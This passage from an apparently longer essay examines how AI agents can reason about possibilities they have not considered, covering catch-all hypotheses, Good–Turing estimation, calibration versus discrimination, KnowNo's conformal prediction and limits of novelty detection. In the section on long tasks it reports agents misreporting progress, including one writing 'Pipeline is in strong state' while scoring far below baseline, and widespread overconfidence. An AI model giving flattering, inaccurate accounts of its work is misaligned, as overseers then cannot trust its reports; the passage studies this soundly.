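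A philosopher of science may be able to accept that, but an agent has to act. If the file-clearing agent supposes that its two possibilities are the only ones, it values the question at 0.04, as before. Without that supposition, deleting is worth (1 − τ) · 0.958 plus τ times the payoff if the catch-all is true, where τ is the catch-all's probability. Both τ and that payoff are unknown, so the agent can't compare the total with anything. It could choose a value for τ, but then it would face an objection from the philosopher John Earman, who worried that each new theory would have to take its prior from the catch-all's probability, leaving less for later theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the objection only because they leave τ unspecified, and they concede that it returns once someone fixes a value.

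*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) found another drawback of Wenmackers and Romeijn's version, which doesn't preserve a guarantee that standard Bayesians have. If a standard Bayesian's hypothesis space contains the truth, its predictions will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. The paper offers a modified version that keeps a form of this guarantee.

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends orthodox Bayesianism and does not treat the catch-all as the problem. It describes becoming aware of something as getting better at telling possibilities apart. On this view, the file-clearing agent would have put files with and without a legal hold in one category. That may well be right, but the agent still needs a way to find out which of its categories are too coarse.

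### Expecting to be surprised

Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule for new hypotheses keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones fixed. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a similar principle called "reverse Bayesianism", but Steele and Stefánsson argue that it does not always hold. One of their counterexamples comes from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Suppose you are about to watch someone toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and "lion" a probability of one half each. Then you become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The probability of heads should stay at one half, but the probability of "lion" should fall, so the ratio between them should change.

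A new possibility can therefore upset an agent's old probabilities in ways the agent could not have predicted. Steele and Stefánsson think that anticipating such a change is much more orderly than undergoing one. They argue that the standard Bayesian model needs only modest changes to capture how anticipation affects an agent's choices. They also suggest that a person facing a life-changing decision expects both to learn which outcome she will get and to become aware of outcomes she can't yet conceive of.

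Economists have worked on the same problem since at least the 1990s. In *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) use axioms under which a person may know that she is unaware of something but can't know which event it is. In their example, a person can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti. She has thought about rain but not about revolution. Investing pays 10 without a revolution and −100 with one, whatever the weather, so it is unclear what payoff she should assign to investing if it rains.

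One solution, which Dekel and colleagues trace to Peter Fishburn, is to describe possibilities by their payoffs. An investor doesn't need the concept of a revolution to consider that her investment might lose 100. Walker and Dietz (2011), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, develop this into a full theory of choice for people who believe they are missing something. In their main example, an oil trader can think of only two relevant possibilities, peace or war in the Middle East. She thinks the oil price in six months could be anywhere from $70 to $115 a barrel if peace holds, and from $85 to $130 if war breaks out. She can't say what would make it $75 rather than $110, but she can have beliefs about how likely each price is.

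Walker and Dietz value an action a as

V(a) = Σ π(s) · u(Eₛ[φ(payoff of a)]),

where π(s) is the probability of a named possibility s, and Eₛ averages over the payoffs the trader thinks a might have if s is true. The shape of φ, a utility function, expresses her attitude to payoffs she can't explain. If φ is concave, so that each extra dollar counts for less than the last, she is "ignorance averse" and prefers actions she understands to equally profitable ones that she doesn't.

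Such a person can depart from ordinary expected utility. Suppose the trader can bet either that her oil purchase will pay out more than $1.1 million or that a roulette ball will land in one of 13 chosen pockets out of 37, with a $1,000 prize for either bet. She prefers the roulette bet, which suggests she thinks the oil bet has less than a 13 in 37 chance of winning. She should then think there is more than a 24 in 37 chance that the purchase won't pay that much. But if offered $1,000 for that outcome, she would still rather bet on the other 24 pockets. Walker and Dietz think this can be reasonable, since she knows everything relevant about the wheel but not about oil.

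Describing possibilities by their payoffs helps the file-clearing agent. It could believe that deleting an unneeded file nearly always gains 1 but has a 0.0001 chance of losing 1,000 for some reason it can't name. If it also expects the manager to know the reason, asking is worth about 0.14, so the agent asks. Its beliefs include the possible loss, even though they don't include the legal hold that would cause it.

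Allowing for possibilities it cannot name can also change what the agent does without making it ask for help. Dekel and colleagues discuss the economist David Kreps's idea that people reveal their expectation of unforeseen events by how much flexibility they keep. Someone who thought her list of contingencies was complete could commit today to an action for each one and lose nothing. The file-clearing agent can keep flexibility by archiving a file instead of deleting it. If archiving is worth 0.9 when nobody needs the file, and the agent thinks archiving avoids the unexplained loss, it will prefer archiving to deleting once it gives the loss a probability above about 0.00006.

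How wary the agent is depends on that small probability, which the economic theories don't supply. Walker and Dietz start from a person's willingness to bet and prove that if her choices satisfy certain conditions, she chooses as if she had such beliefs. A theory of this kind can describe an agent that is suitably wary of deletions or one that isn't wary at all, so a designer can't use it to decide which one to build.

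### A price for the unforeseeable

Karni and Vierø published a theory of "awareness of unawareness" in 2017. *Unintended Consequences*, which Vierø co-wrote, has a parallel model for agents that reason about cause and effect. Leaving out later rounds, the value of an action a is

V*(a) = ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · V(a).

V(a) is the ordinary expected value of action a, calculated from the possibilities the agent has in mind. ξ(a) is the probability the agent assigns to the action leading to something its beliefs can't explain. v* is the agent's best guess at the value of such a discovery. The agent can't work out v* by imagining the discovery, because a discovery it could imagine would not be unforeseeable.

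Suppose the file-clearing agent sets v* at −1,000 and believes that asking the manager removes the chance of a surprise. Deleting is then worth (1 − ξ) · 0.958 − 1,000ξ, and asking is worth 0.998 − 0.1 = 0.898, so the agent asks if ξ is above about 0.00006. The model can affect a single choice only if the agent believes some actions are less likely to surprise it than others. If it thought all actions, including asking, were equally likely to surprise it, v* would add the same amount to every option's value and the rest of each value would shrink by the same proportion, leaving the ranking unchanged.

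*Unintended Consequences* does not derive either number. The agent has to guess both, along with a rule for revising the chance of surprise after each observation. Even the sign of v* is left open, and if v* is positive, a chance of surprise would count in favor of deleting the file. The paper seems to be more about curiosity than caution, since it describes how novelty can attract an agent to an action when the familiar ones have little value.

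Experience could in principle correct a bad guess, but only if the agent sees a result it didn't expect. *Unintended Consequences* compares two stories. In colonial India, a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, people start breeding cobras to collect it, and the number of snakes rises. He can't explain the increase, so he has to think again. In the other story, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing the sun won't rise otherwise. They never skip a day, so every sunrise confirms their belief.

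The file-clearing agent is more like the tribe. If it deletes a file under legal hold, no problem appears, perhaps for months, until a lawyer asks for the file. In the meantime, each deletion without a visible problem looks like a reason to lower ξ.

### Counting past surprises

An agent can best estimate its chance of being surprised from a record of earlier surprises. Grant and Quiggin (2012) give the basic argument in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*. A decision maker can accept a claim by induction if she believes it was true at some time in the past and doesn't believe that it was ever false. If she has ever discovered something she hadn't considered, she knows that the claim "there exist possibilities of which I am unaware" was true before the discovery. She has no reason from experience to believe that it was ever false, so she may conclude that it is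 true now.

This is a sound reason for humility, but a single discovery is enough to support the conclusion equally for every later decision. Grant and Quiggin add that an agent can learn from experience which actions she understands well. In the 1920s, Australian conservationists released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. According to Steele and Stefánsson, this worked, while some other imported pest controls turned out badly. Someone considering another imported species today can expect trouble of an unknown kind, but needn't expect it from pulling the plants up by hand.

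Good–Turing estimation gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has recorded yet. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. I. J. Good, who also proved the theorem on the value of information, published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 tasks and its log contains several kinds of surprise, such as a file that another program needed or a folder that was the only copy. If 12 kinds appear exactly once in the log, the chance that the next task brings a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent.

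If we shuffle the 1,000 tasks, the last one contains a kind of surprise not found in the other 999 when that kind appears only once in the log. This is true of 12 tasks, and every task is equally likely to come last, so the chance is 12 in 1,000. Adding one more task makes very little difference, so the chance is about the same for the next task.

No earlier proposal in this section does as well. The agent doesn't need to name the next surprise or guess how many kinds there are, and the number comes from data. But it rests on several assumptions:

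- The next task comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If the company moves the agent from the marketing drive to the legal department's, the old log says little about the new work.
- Someone noticed the earlier surprises. A held file that the agent deleted without anyone finding out is in the log as a success. The estimate therefore covers only the kinds of surprise that people tend to discover, and the agent usually depends on them to tell it.
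- Someone sorted the surprises into kinds sensibly. If the log files everything under "should not have deleted", there is one kind, seen many times, and the estimate drops to zero.

The figure is also rough, since luck could easily have made the count 8 or 16. It gives the chance of a new kind of surprise but not the size of the loss. If a typical surprise causes a loss of 5, a 1.2 percent chance means an expected loss of 0.06, which is less than the 0.1 lost by asking, so the agent shouldn't ask. If a typical surprise causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 12 and the agent should ask every time. The agent could use the average loss from past surprises, but one very large loss that hasn't happened yet could outweigh all the past ones.

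### The same reserve for every action

Even with a good estimate, the agent still has to decide which files to ask about. Suppose it reserves the same probability ε for an unnamed disaster whatever it does, that the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, and that asking would prevent it. Leaving aside the named possibilities, asking prevents an expected loss of 1,000ε. If asking itself means a loss of 0.1, the agent asks only if ε is above 0.0001. (Counting the 0.04 from the colleague lowers the threshold to the 0.00006 given earlier.) Since ε is the same for every file, the agent asks about all of them or none, so the reserve makes it more cautious but doesn't help it choose which files to ask about.

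In practice, losses differ from one action to the next. Take a reserve of 0.001, so that the agent asks whenever it thinks a surprise could cost more than 100:

| File | Loss the agent expects from a surprise | Reserve × loss | Does it ask? | Has it missed a legal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 1,000 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Signed contract under legal hold | 1,000 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Cafeteria menu | 10 | 0.01 | No | No |
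| Cafeteria menu under legal hold | 10 | 0.01 | No | Yes |

The agent asks where the stakes look high, whether or not its model is wrong there. If contracts are under legal hold more often than menus are, the rule will do better than chance, because high stakes will tend to coincide with missing possibilities. But in the last row the real loss is also 1,000, since the menu is evidence in a lawsuit over food poisoning. The agent doesn't know why anyone would want an old menu, so it both thinks little is at stake and sees no need to ask.

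Grant and Quiggin describe the general difficulty. By the agent's own model, a rule that departs from maximizing expected utility can never improve the result and may make it worse. Someone who is aware of all the relevant possibilities can work out whether the rule pays, so Grant and Quiggin suggest thinking of it as advice from a better-informed adviser. (They use this to defend a version of the precautionary principle, which bears on the case for fixed rules.)

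The natural response is to keep a separate count for each type of task. If 10 of the 12 one-off surprises came from 100 tasks in the legal department's folders, and the other 2 from 900 tasks elsewhere, the estimates are 10 percent and about 0.2 percent. The reserve then differs between files for a reason related to the agent's ignorance. Steele and Stefánsson have this in mind when they write that people learn where they tend to overlook things, and it can make a self-assessed trigger selective. But it works only if the missing possibility is correlated with something the agent records. A count by folder won't single out the one menu under legal hold among hundreds of ordinary ones.

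It also takes a lot of data. With a possible loss of 1,000, both estimates are far above the threshold of 0.0001, so the agent would still ask about every file. To stop asking in some folder, it needs evidence that surprises there are rarer than one in 10,000. A run of 1,000 tasks without a surprise isn't enough, because a true rate of 0.3 percent, 30 times the threshold, would produce such a run about one time in twenty. Ruling out rates above the threshold with the same confidence takes about 30,000 tasks without a surprise, and someone would have to check what happened after each one.

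## Does better calibration reveal what an agent has left out?

Designers can also use a record of past results to correct an agent's confidence. If an agent reports 99.8 percent confidence but has been right 98.8 percent of the time, a designer can lower its stated confidence to match. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the agent is right, on average over many cases. It matters here because an overconfident agent asks for help too rarely.

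### Right on average

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, says it is 99 percent sure before each one, and fails on 100 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but it was exactly as confident about the 100 failures as about the 9,900 successes. If it asked for help whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold, it would ask about all 10,000 actions or none. Its confidence scores would not help a reviewer with time for 100 checks choose which actions to check, and picking at random would find one failure on average.

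This agent lacks discrimination, the ability to be less confident in the cases that will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The agent that always says "99 percent" scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

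A second agent also fails on 100 of 10,000 actions. It reports 99.9 percent confidence on 9,000 actions and fails on 9 of them, and it reports 90.9 percent confidence on the other 1,000 and fails on 91. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is about 0.91, and it would catch 91 of the 100 failures by asking about those 1,000 actions.

The Brier score, a popular combined measure, barely distinguishes the two agents: the first scores 0.0099 and the second 0.0092, where lower is better. The score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes its three parts: one for calibration, one for separating easy cases from hard ones, and one that depends only on how often the agent succeeds. When failures are rare, the last part is much larger than the other two.

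*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a badly calibrated agent with good discrimination can still send the less certain half of its work to human reviewers, because this only requires ranking its work by confidence.

Better calibration can correct an agent's confidence without revealing what it has left out. The file-clearing agent is 99.8 percent sure that each deletion is correct, but legal holds make another 1 percent of deletions wrong. Recalibration lowers its confidence to the correct 98.8 percent, but the agent still knows nothing about legal holds. If it treats the extra errors as files that colleagues need, its estimate of the value of asking rises from 0.04 to 0.24. That exceeds the 0.1 penalty for asking, so the agent asks about every file. This protects the files under legal hold, but only by making the agent more cautious about everything at once,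 as an equal reserve for every action would.

### A forecaster who can't doubt her calibration

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability can't suspect her own miscalibration, at least if she learns how her forecasts turn out. An agent that meets both conditions therefore can't use this suspicion as a reason to ask for help.

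Each day she states the probability of rain tomorrow, knowing what happened on every day so far. Someone picks out certain days for a test, using any rule that relies only on what she knew the day before. Among the test days up to day k, let pₖ be the fraction on which it rained and πₖ her average forecast. If the number of test days keeps growing, then

pₖ − πₖ → 0 with probability one, according to her own beliefs.

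This is because each forecast is her best estimate given everything she knows. Whatever has happened so far, she expects her next error to be zero on average, and errors of this kind cancel out over a long run.

The theorem shows only that the forecaster is certain she is calibrated, and she may be wrong. Suppose that each day she names a temperature that she thinks has an equal chance of being above or below tomorrow's high, and over many days 80 percent of the highs are above it. By her own beliefs, this is a very unlikely coincidence that has no bearing on tomorrow. Likewise, an agent that strictly follows Bayes' law can't treat the possibility that it is systematically miscalibrated as a reason to ask for help, because it gives that possibility zero probability.

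A forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she considers them independent (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982, *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*). The file-clearing agent seldom learns what became of a file, so it can have some doubts about its calibration. If it is undecided between its two models of file use, which put the rate of wrong deletions at 0.1 and 0.3 percent, it expects its estimate of 0.2 percent to be slightly miscalibrated. But neither model allows for a rate of 1.2 percent.

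As Dawid concluded, outcomes can still expose a miscalibrated forecaster, whatever she believes, if someone compares them with her forecasts. The designers of a program for medical diagnosis change or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality, and he thought people should treat their own beliefs just as tentatively. He admitted that doing so breaks the rules of coherent belief and does not guarantee better forecasts. He also doubted that any set of beliefs could include a check on its own calibration and stay coherent, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can.

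In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane objected that the forecaster has already stated how she would respond to every possible sequence of events, so no sequence gives her a reason to start again. He also said that no human could list all those events. The second point weakens the first, since someone who could make that list would not have left out any possibilities.

A wrong model can look well calibrated even with a scorekeeper. Dawid considers a forecaster who assumes that each day's weather is independent of the day before. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of all days but on 60 percent of days that follow a rainy one. She will settle on a forecast of 30 percent every day, and her overall record will look perfect. The error appears only if someone looks separately at the days after rain. Similarly, someone who sorted the agent's deletions by legal hold would see that it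 had been 99.8 percent sure about the files under hold and wrong every time, but they could sort the files that way only if they knew about legal holds.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a set of scored cases into a rule for asking, without assuming that the agent's own probabilities are accurate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that take their plans from a language model. In their opening example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

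1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four candidate actions.
2. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
3. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
4. Before deployment, people mark the correct option in 400 calibration cases held back for this purpose. The program finds the threshold that the correct option's score reaches in a chosen share of these cases, such as 85 percent.
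5. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If one option survives, the robot carries it out. If more than one survives, it asks a person to choose, and if the right action is not listed, the person supplies it.

For a target of 85 percent, the threshold is the 341st-highest score that a correct option received in the 400 cases. If the new case comes from the same source, its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore reaches the threshold with probability at least 341/401, or just over 85 percent. This is the same shuffling argument that supports Good–Turing estimation. (In practice, Ren and colleagues set the threshold a little more cautiously, to have 99 percent confidence that their particular 400 cases were not a lucky draw.)

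The researchers tested KnowNo on two physical robots with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. They compared it with a simpler method that added options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passed a cutoff. They tuned that cutoff to match KnowNo's planning success.

| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
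| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen errands (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0 |

KnowNo met its targets for planning, though the kitchen robot's arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. It asked for help less often than the simpler method, but still asked a lot. When GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the letters D and E, replaced PaLM 2, planning success in the kitchen stayed at 87 percent and the help rate rose to 86 percent, so a worse model can still meet the target if it asks more.

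### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over many cases, if the person helps faithfully and the text describes every relevant object. It would still hold if all the failures were of one kind. In one test, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", and the kitchen had two closed drawers. The model favored the top drawer so strongly that no other option remained, so the robot didn't ask. The person did mean the top drawer, but the robot couldn't have known that from the instruction.

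The fifth option is a catch-all hypothesis, but it has an advantage over the usual kind because its threshold comes from data. Conformal prediction can set how often the agent asks, but the model's scores determine which files it asks about. Suppose 4 of 400 calibration files are under legal hold, so the correct answer for them is "an option not listed here", and the model gives this option the same tiny score for every file. With a target of 85 percent, the agent can miss all four holds and still meet the target. With a target of 99.5 percent, the threshold has to drop far enough to include the option for those four files, which also includes it for every other file, so the agent asks about all of them.

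Also, the four files help only if the person who marked the calibration cases knew about legal holds. Someone who didn't would have marked "delete" as correct, and the guarantee would then cover agreement with that person's mistakes.

The 341/401 argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of all the cases, old and new, doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, but a move to a different department usually breaks it. Suppose an agent handles everything correctly except legal holds, and 1 percent of the files on the marketing drive are under hold. It is right 99 percent of the time there. If it moves to the legal department, where the share might be 30 percent, it is right 70 percent of the time. The model's scores and the threshold may stay the same, so the agent may ask no more often than before. New calibration cases from the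 legal department would restore the guarantee, but someone has to realize that the agent needs them.

An agent's own actions can also break exchangeability, because each step affects what it sees next. Ren and colleagues deal with this by treating a whole task as one case and using the lowest score that the correct option receives at any step. Their guarantee covers complete tasks if new tasks come from the same source as the old ones.

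*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) applies the method to AI agents more generally. It samples an agent's answer repeatedly and certifies how reliable the most frequent one is, with a single figure for a given agent and task. But repeated sampling doesn't help if the model never produces the right answer. Ren and colleagues tested a rival method that queried the model with 20 different prompts. In some scenarios the model never chose the correct option, so the method gave that option a probability of zero.

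### Confidence on long tasks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured both calibration and discrimination in language-model agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. For each task, a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work started or after reviewing the result.

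| Model | Actual success | Average confidence after review | AUROC before starting | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were badly overconfident, and their confidence was close to chance at separating successes from failures. Reviewing the finished work did not clearly help any of them, though with only 100 tasks the differences between columns could be luck.

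Kaddour and colleagues then recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, using a standard formula fitted to the outcomes. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of correction moves the estimates up or down without changing their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58 and the model is no better at picking out its failures. This is the clearest evidence that calibration can become almost perfect in practice without any improvement in discrimination.

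Doubt that arose during the work was not much use either. Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident over the course of 97 percent of its tasks, but its confidence fell by more on average when it succeeded (46 percentage points) than when it failed (38). Telling the reviewers to look for bugs was more promising. On one task, a reviewer was 85 percent sure that a one-line change was correct. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that another part of the program would drop the new field and put the chance at 25 percent, and the change did fail. Such instructions might lead a model to consider a possibility that it can represent but had overlooked. Looking for bugs made Gemini and Claude better at telling successes from failures, though not by a statistically significant amount, and did not improve GPT.

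Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied how models act on their confidence by offering each one nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, and the tasks were chosen so that the model could do about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to earn much more by the ninth contract, mostly by turning down more work. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. In a separate test on longer software tasks, only four of ten models were significantly better at predicting success after finishing than after the first step.

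Newer results also show overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before they acted. Every model overestimated its chances, by 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent working on a long research task wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395.

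Other signals may be more accurate than the model's stated confidence. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used the internal activity of three small models as they worked to predict success more accurately than methods that use only the output. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a separate predictor on features of an agent's whole run, such as how uncertain its early steps were, and reports gains in both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. These results are evidence against the view that self-assessment remains near chance. Such a predictor could detect a possibility the agent has not represented if it left some trace in the model, for example because a folder's name suggested a court case. But if a file under legal hold looks exactly like an unneeded one to the agent, the agent's internal activity will be the same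 for both apart from random variation, and no predictor can tell them apart.

### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

A single confidence score can't show whether an agent doubts its action or doesn't understand what the user wants. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates the two. At each step, the model states how confident it is in its next action and rates how much the request leaves unspecified on a scale from 0 to 1. If that rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask the user for clarification.

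Matsnev adapted two benchmarks, one for online shopping and one for household chores in a text-based simulation, and made half the requests incomplete. A shopping request might omit the color or material, and a chore might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the original. Each of five models attempted 100 tasks per benchmark. Below, precision is the share of the tasks a model asked about that were incomplete, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks it asked about.

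| Model | Shopping: precision | Shopping: recall | Chores: precision | Chores: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 11% | 94% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 55% | 70% | 59% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 83% | 74% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 51% | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 26% | 71% | 73% |

On chores, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 73 percent higher than with a single confidence score and 36 percent higher than with a single score that the agent could look back on at later steps. But the average was only 0.68, and an agent that always asked would score 0.67. F1 doesn't count the times an agent correctly chooses not to ask, so an agent that always asks can still score well. On shopping, the average was 0.46, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked about complete requests more often than about incomplete ones.

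The extra self-assessment also seems to have taken effort away from the task. Across all models and benchmarks, average task success was 28.6 percent with the single score and 27.0 percent with two. Matsnev also found that apparently good discrimination can be misleading. On the original chores benchmark, one way of combining GPT-5.1's confidence across steps gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the confidence with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, because failed attempts took more steps and the combined score fell as the number of steps grew.

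The agent already knew to look for most of the missing details in this study. The shopping instructions, for instance, give color and size as examples of what a request might leave out. So the results measure how well agents notice that a request lacks a kind of detail they already know about, which is easier than noticing that there are kinds they have not considered.

### Fewer questions about known possibilities

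Calibration helps an agent ask the right number of questions about the possibilities it already considers. Suppose the file-clearing agent estimates the chance that a colleague needs a file at 0.01, when the true chance is 0.002. It then values a question at 0.2 and asks about every file. If a designer calibrates it against complaints from colleagues, it learns the true rate, values a question at 0.04, and stops asking. Over 10,000 files, this saves 1,000 in the manager's time and loses 400 in files that colleagues needed, a net gain of 600.

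However, the manager's answers had also kept the agent from deleting about 100 files under legal hold. No colleague complains when those files are deleted, so the agent's record still looks perfectly calibrated after it deletes them, at a loss of 1,000 each.

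## Can an agent notice that a situation is new, or that nothing it believes explains it?

The file-clearing agent's confidence comes from weighing the possibilities it already has against each other. An agent can also use two signals that don't depend on that comparison. Novelty detection checks whether a file resembles the files the agent learned from, and a test for misfit checks whether any of its hypotheses explains what it has observed. Either signal could lead the agent to ask about a file even if it has never considered legal holds.

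### How a novelty detector scores an input

A novelty detector scores each input and flags it when the score crosses a threshold. Designers usually set the threshold using only familiar inputs, because they rarely have examples of the new ones the detector will meet. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes four families of methods. Some detectors use a classifier's confidence, some estimate how probable the input is, and some measure its distance from earlier inputs. Others compress the input and rebuild it, and treat a poor copy as a sign of novelty.

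Suppose the agent records how long ago someone last opened each file and how large the file is. The files it learned from average 40 months and 5 megabytes, with standard deviations of 10 months and 1 megabyte. If the two measurements are unrelated, a simple distance from the average is

d = √( ((months − 40) / 10)² + ((megabytes − 5) / 1)² ).

A file of 7 megabytes that nobody has opened for 50 months has a distance of 2.24. If both measurements follow a bell curve, about 5 percent of the original files have a distance above 2.45. A threshold of 2.45 would not flag this file, but it would flag a 15-megabyte video of the same age, which has a distance of about 10.

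For bell curves like these, the likelihood of a file is proportional to exp(−d²/2), so scoring files by likelihood puts them in the same order as scoring them by d. But in general, a likely input may not be typical. Suppose nine in ten files are documents, the rest are images, and the agent checks them in batches of 100. The most likely sequence is 100 documents in a row, so a detector that scores whole batches by likelihood would rate it the most familiar, even though it should turn up only about once in 38,000 batches.

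### When a detector can learn

The theory of novelty detection asks how well any detector can do if it has learned only from familiar inputs. Suppose a share α of the inputs it later meets are new. Its error rate is

(1 − α) × (share of familiar inputs it flags) + α × (share of new inputs it misses).

Researchers call detection "learnable" for a range of situations if some method, given enough familiar examples, gets close to the lowest error rate any available detector could reach in each one.

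In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that detecting new inputs is not learnable in general when the same input could be either familiar or new. For example, two offices have the same familiar files, 5 percent of which are old cafeteria menus. Later, a tenth of the files in each office are of a new kind. In one office, the new files are videos, which look unlike anything seen before. In the other, they are menus under legal hold, which look exactly like other menus.

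| What the detector does with menus | Error rate where the new files are videos | Error rate where they are menus under hold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags them | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Accepts them | 0% | 10% |

The detector should accept menus in one office and flag them in the other. But its training files are the same in both, so collecting more of those files doesn't help determine whether it should accept a menu or flag it. Fang and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for AUROC, which measures discrimination without a threshold.

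Fang and colleagues found that detection can fail even without overlap, depending on which detectors the method can choose from. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, a standard design, they proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened this result. They allowed any detector and set no advance limit on the number of examples, so a method could use its own rule for when to stop. Detection is still not learnable if designers can assume only that there is no overlap. For every method, there are situations where the expected error rate is at least α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that are new. If a tenth of inputs are new, that is 9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a detector that never raises an alarm.

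In a simplified version of the problem, each file has a serial number with so many digits that the training files cover almost none of the possible numbers. Familiar files can have any number except one, and new files always have that one. If the detector accepts a share s of the numbers, it wrongly flags 1 − s of the familiar files. Averaged over all the numbers that could be the exception, it misses new files with probability s. If a tenth of files are new, its average error rate is 0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s, which is lowest when s is 1. The detector therefore does best on average by never raising an alarm.

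Garov and Chaudhuri used candidate detectors of this kind, each accepting every number between 0 and 1 except one, to disprove a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The conjecture was that detection is learnable if some candidate detector is perfect and the candidates are simple enough to learn from labeled examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri also worked out which further assumptions make detection possible:

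| What designers can assume | Is detection learnable? | Can they say in advance how many examples are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and new inputs never overlap | No | No |
| They are always more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
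| They never overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a region with no dents or holes | Not with two or more measurements per input | Not with two or more measurements per input |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar inputs are spread out rather than concentrated on points or edges | Yes | Not with two or more measurements per input |

When a known minimum distance separates new inputs from familiar ones, a detector can accept any input closer than that to a familiar example and flag the rest. It never misses a new input, because none can be that close, and it raises fewer false alarms as its examples cover more of the familiar region.

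If the region of familiar inputs has no dents or holes, the detector can accept everything that lies between its examples. This can fail badly if nearly all the familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle. Any finite set of examples on the edge forms the corners of a polygon, and the rest of the edge lies outside it, so the detector would flag nearly every familiar input it had not already seen.

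Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well in practice because real data have such helpful properties. They note that popular test sets keep familiar and new inputs apart. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the new ones clearly differ in both subject and style, but they warn against expecting one method to work everywhere. So a good score on such a test set is evidence that a detector can recognize inputs that look very different from familiar ones.

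Files under legal hold meet none of the conditions in the table, since a hold changes nothing that the agent records, and the overlap is complete. Even where a gap exists, designers have to know its size in advance, measured in whatever features the detector uses. They can hardly know that without some idea of what the new inputs will be. (Some formal guarantees about asking for help depend on similar assumptions about distance.)

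### Unusual inputs and changed meanings

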